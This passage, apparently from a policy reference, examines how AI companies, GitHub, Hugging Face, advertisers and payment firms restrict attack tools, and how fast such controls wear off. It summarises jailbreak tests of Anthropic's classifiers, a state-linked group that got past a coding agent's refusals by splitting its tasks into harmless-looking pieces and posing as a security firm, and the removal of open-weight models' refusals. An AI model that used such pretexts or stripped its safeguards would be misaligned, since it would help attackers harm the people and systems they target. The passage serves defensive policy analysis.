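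## Controls applied by AI companies, hosting sites and payment firms

When the Commerce Department wanted to stop foreigners from using Fable 5, it had to go through Anthropic, the only company that could switch the model off. Companies with that kind of control turn customers away every day without a government order. People who sell or use attack tools may depend on an AI company for the model, a hosting site for the code, an advertising network for customers and a payment firm for the money, and each of these suppliers acts under its own rules.

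| Supplier | What usually triggers action | Who decides | Where a refused customer can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | A forbidden request or a suspicious pattern of use | Automatic filters, then staff | A new or stolen account, or another model |
| Code host | Reports that attackers are using a project | The host's staff | Copies on the same site or elsewhere |
| Model host | Reports of illegal or abusive content | The host's staff | Other hosts and file sharing |
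| Advertising network | An advert that breaks its rules | Automatic review, then staff | New advertising accounts, or Telegram |
| Payment firm | Legal or financial risk | The processor, under card-network rules | Cryptocurrency |

### Guardrails, bans and identity checks

A company that hosts its own model can add filters as well as training the model to refuse. Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic described one design in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They listed permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had a language model generate examples of each, and trained two classifiers on the results. One classifier checks what the user sends, and the other checks the answer as the model produces it and can cut it off. In a test with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts, the classifiers reduced the success rate from 86 to 4.4 per cent. They also increased the computing needed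 by about 24 per cent and refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary requests. When Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration, four people got through all eight levels within days.

Those tests concerned chemical weapons, which few people have an innocent reason to explore in detail. Hacking requests are harder to filter because attackers and defenders ask for much the same things. Complaints on criminal forums suggest that guardrails still hinder criminals.

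Companies usually ban accounts only after staff have noticed a pattern. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. The operators had split the job into harmless-looking pieces and told the model that they worked for a security firm. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and closed the accounts as it found them over the next ten days. The bans only limited the damage, and a banned user can open another account or buy a stolen one.

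Identity checks make it harder for banned users to return. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required a government identity document from organisations that want to use some of its advanced models through the API, and each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. A forged document can still pass the check if the forgery isn't detected.

Companies are harder to identify than individuals. The Atlantic Council argues that selling through foreign subsidiaries and using a model's answers to copy it raise the same basic problem of knowing who the customer is and whether to trust them. In September 2025 Anthropic began refusing companies that are more than half owned by entities in countries it doesn't serve, including China. The rule formally bars Chinese companies from buying through a Singaporean subsidiary, but it doesn't stop a customer who lies, as Anthropic says Alibaba did with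 its fraudulent accounts.

### Access for vetted defenders

OpenAI and Anthropic now loosen the limits for people they have vetted, to avoid blocking security staff along with attackers. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals verify their identity, companies apply for whole teams, and researchers who need even looser limits can ask for an invitation. Approved users still may not steal data, make malware or test systems without permission. In April, OpenAI added a version of its model that refuses fewer security tasks, for users who had passed further checks.

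Anthropic was more selective with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced that April. Through Project Glasswing, it offered the model to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Individual professionals could apply to a separate verification programme, which eased restrictions on Anthropic's ordinary models for work such as authorised penetration testing.

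Critics can object that Glasswing favours large firms. Anthropic can reasonably answer that fixing a flaw in Windows or Chrome protects far more people than fixing one in a small company's accounting software. But some partners, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and early access gives them an advantage over smaller competitors. A hospital or a volunteer maintainer may also need the help more. Anthropic donated money and usage credits to open-source projects, which reduces the problem but gives outsiders no say in who gets access. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of decisions to hold back AI systems, does not account for several risks of controlled access, including discriminatory denial, surveillance of users and sudden withdrawal.

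Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis published by Anthropic. Finding a flaw protects nobody until users install a fix. By mid-November VulnCheck could trace only 442 published flaws to the programme. Some fixes never get a catalogue entry, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure how many flaws remain open. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* calls for records of who received access, how long fixes took to reach users, and how often the provider refused defensive work, arguing that without them nobody can tell a real head start from "privileged access that never became protection".

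Vetting also creates something worth stealing, as the adverts for vetted accounts on criminal forums suggest.

### What GitHub and Hugging Face allow

In March 2021 a Vietnamese researcher, Nguyen Jang, posted code on GitHub that combined two flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email server. Microsoft had released patches eight days earlier, but about 82,000 servers still lacked them and several groups were breaking into them. GitHub removed the code within hours.

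Many researchers objected that GitHub, which Microsoft owns, hosted plenty of exploits for other companies' products. Marcus Hutchins, a malware researcher, defended GitHub, saying it was reckless to release a complete attack while so many servers were exposed. The removal was defensible on its merits, but the critics also had a point, because the product under attack belonged to the company making the decision.

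GitHub published a draft policy that April and adopted a revised version in June after public comment. The policy expressly permits dual-use security research, including exploits and malware samples. It forbids using the site to directly support unlawful attacks, for example by hosting components that malware downloads during an attack. If attackers abuse dual-use code very widely in this way, GitHub may restrict it, usually by putting it behind a login and only as a last resort by removing it. The owner can appeal. Read literally, the policy would have justified removing the Exchange exploit only if attackers were fetching it from GitHub during their attacks.

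The policy therefore allows ordinary toolkits such as garak, even if criminals find them useful. GitHub is stricter about tools designed to make fake intimate images, which it banned in 2024. In January 2025, *Wired* found copies of a banned project still on the site. Anyone who has downloaded a project can upload it again under another name, so removing it mostly affects people who don't already have a copy.

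Hugging Face allows uncensored models and hosts thousands that are advertised as such on their pages. Its content rules mainly address harms such as malware, illegal material, harassment and non-consensual sexual content, not whether a model refuses requests. Developers label adult models as not suitable for every audience. They can also choose to make users share contact details and wait for approval before downloading, but someone who has removed a model's refusals has little reason to do so. Hugging Face occasionally intervenes, as in 2022, when it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a notoriously abusive message board.

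Both sites thus judge mainly by use and content rather than capability, and Hugging Face has no obvious workable alternative. A ban on models without guardrails would cover the basic models that developers build on, and anyone could still remove the refusals from a permitted model at home. A temporary restriction also makes more sense for an exploit than for an uncensored model, because system owners can patch against the exploit in the meantime.

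### Advertising and payment

Advertising networks can cut sellers off from customers who would never visit a criminal forum. In June 2025 Meta sued a Hong Kong company that had advertised on Facebook and Instagram apps for making fake nude pictures. Meta said the company kept finding ways to place adverts after reviewers removed them. Networks have less reason to refuse adverts for humanizers, because humanizers are legal.

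Payment firms have more power, because a subscription business can survive a lost advert more easily than lost income. The best evidence comes from booters, services that knock websites offline for a monthly fee. For *Stress Testing the Booters* (2016), Karami, Park and McCoy reported booters' payment accounts to PayPal, which then limited the accounts. Many of the services struggled to take money and some closed. Bitcoin was a poor substitute, since a booter that accepted only Bitcoin turned a much smaller share of its registered users into paying customers. Buying cryptocurrency is easier now, and the sellers of Kriminal and similar chatbots rely on it from the start instead of taking cards, so card companies can't cut them off.

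Pressure from payment firms can also push a trade to another site without shrinking it. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, lost its card processor over explicit AI-generated content. That month it also banned models made to imitate real people, under pressure from payment firms and new laws. In July, 404 Media found that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face.

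### How controls wear out

All these measures make an AI capability more expensive or more troublesome to obtain. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND study (Sytsma, 2026), offers a framework for working out how long such measures last. Actors compare what a capability is worth to them with what it costs to acquire. Once a leading developer has demonstrated the capability, the cost tends to fall as hardware improves, algorithms get more efficient and knowledge spreads. More actors then find it worth having. The controls allow access for only some of these actors, so the number they have to keep out grows.

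Suppose a capability is worth at least $1 million to 10 actors, at least $100,000 to 100, and at least $10,000 to 1,000. At a cost of $1 million, 10 actors want it, which the regime can tolerate. When the cost falls to $100,000, the regime must stop 90 actors, and at $10,000 it must stop 990. If investigating and stopping each one costs $1 million, the total rises from $90 million to $990 million. An approach that costs $20 million to set up and $100,000 per actor would cost $29 million for 90 actors and $119 million for 990.

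Controls can therefore weaken even when nobody changes the policy. Sytsma finds that a regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. Sytsma's model suggests, though this is an interpretation and not Sytsma's own list, that the conditions are that acquisition costs keep falling, demand outgrows the access that the regime tolerates, and the burden of enforcement outgrows what the regime can sustain. If this reading is right, governments and companies can do little about the long-run fall in costs, but they can raise costs temporarily to hold back demand and choose enforcement methods that they can sustain as the number of actors grows.

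A control that raises the price of a capability deters only actors who value it at more than the old price but less than the new one. For example, raising the price from $100,000 to $200,000 deters someone who values the capability at $150,000, but not a government that values it at $5 million.

### How much time a higher cost buys

The following calculation is this reference's own illustration, not RAND's. If the cost of a capability falls r-fold each year and a control multiplies it by m, the cost returns to its starting point after

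12 × ln m / ln r months.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. At that rate, if a control raises the cost tenfold, the cost returns to its earlier level in about 11 months (12 × ln 10 / ln 13). If a control doubles the cost, this takes about three months.

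The result depends heavily on how fast costs fall. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given level of performance falls fastest just after a model first reaches that level, at 75-fold a year, and that the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates for two mathematics benchmarks that differ more from each other than either does from the overall average.

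| Yearly fall in cost | Where the rate comes from | Delay if a control doubles the cost | Delay if it raises the cost tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.23-fold | AIME 2024, a mathematics contest | 7 months | 24 months |
| 4.7-fold | Epoch AI, two years after a level is first reached | 5 months | 18 months |
| 13-fold | Epoch AI's average | 3 months | 11 months |
| 24.5-fold | MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems | 3 months | 9 months |
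| 75-fold | Epoch AI, when a level is first reached | 2 months | 6 months |

A control on a brand-new capability may therefore wear off fastest, just when people are most worried about it.

These rates may not apply to attack tools. The five benchmarks behind Epoch AI's figure cover mathematics, science and games of skill, according to Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), and an attacker pays for much more than model use. Suppose that an attack takes $1,000 of model use and $1,000 of other things, such as servers, stolen passwords and somebody to move the money. After a year of 13-fold decline, the model use costs $77, but the attack still costs $1,077. Cheaper models alone could never fully offset a control that doubled the total cost, because the other costs would then be $2,000, as much as the whole attack cost originally.

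Costs can also fall suddenly. When a developer publishes a strong model's weights, everyone with suitable hardware can get the model on the same day, which a smooth rate of decline doesn't capture. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* acknowledges this limitation in its own model, which assumes that no shock affects every actor at once.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, reaches a similar conclusion in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The cost of training the very best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any particular older model falls. She therefore thinks restricting access is the wrong way to manage misuse for longer than a couple of years, though she accepts that it may have a place in a broader strategy.

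### The open-weight gap in cybersecurity

The time between a closed model and an equally capable open-weight one more directly measures how long access limits can last. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026), Barry found that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber abilities, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

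Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gets similar results from its own tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap has broadly held. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, five months after the release of the closed model it matched on three simulated networks.

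An open-weight model that trails closed models by only a few months can still be much less capable if closed models have just improved sharply. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, but probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work when it came out.

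Open-weight models also have weaker guardrails. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques that failed on protected Claude models. They work for Claude's developer, a competitor of GLM's, so the comparison needs some caution. In any case, a determined attacker could remove GLM-5.3's safeguards.

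In mid-August, Z.ai was letting only selected security partners use GLM-5.3 in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By the end of September, Fasano and colleagues described the model as available without meaningful safeguards.

Defenders in programmes like Glasswing therefore have a head start of roughly half a year. In the earlier example of 1,000 vulnerable systems, owners repair half of those remaining every 30 days. If the patch is ready on the first day of a 195-day head start, about 11 systems are still exposed at the end, compared with about 350 if finding the flaw and writing the patch takes 150 days. How quickly defenders act therefore matters at least as much as an extra month of secrecy.

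### Protecting the later steps

Sytsma recommends using the delay that controls create to build defences at later stages between capability and harm. An attacker with a capable model still needs other things, which vary with the kind of harm. Some of these may stay scarce, and therefore possible to control, long after the model has spread.

The case for acting against the use of a tool, rather than its sale, is strongest where an attack needs something physical or closely regulated. A fraudster with a perfect face-swap program still has to get money out through a bank, so payment firms can act against the fraud even if they never identified the sale of the program. For example, banks can delay transfers from new accounts, and the delay works equally well whichever model the fraudster used.

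Hacking offers fewer such points, because an attacker may need only a computer and an unpatched target. Defenders can make unpatched targets scarcer by delivering fixes faster. Mozilla publishes some security fixes in the source code of its Firefox browser before users receive them. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the AI model GLM-5.3 used those fixes to work out the underlying flaws and build attacks on six recent Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. A user had only to load a web page for the attacker to read files and steal saved passwords.

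An account ban would not have stopped this attack, because anyone can run the model privately. Mozilla could shorten the time between publishing a fix and shipping it, which would protect users regardless of which model an attacker used.

When criminals stop using hosted models, police also lose the AI company's records of the criminals' prompts. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* urges the UK to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open-weight models before criminal use becomes routine. Investigators would still have evidence from later steps in the crime, such as the rented server, the stolen login and the account that received the money.
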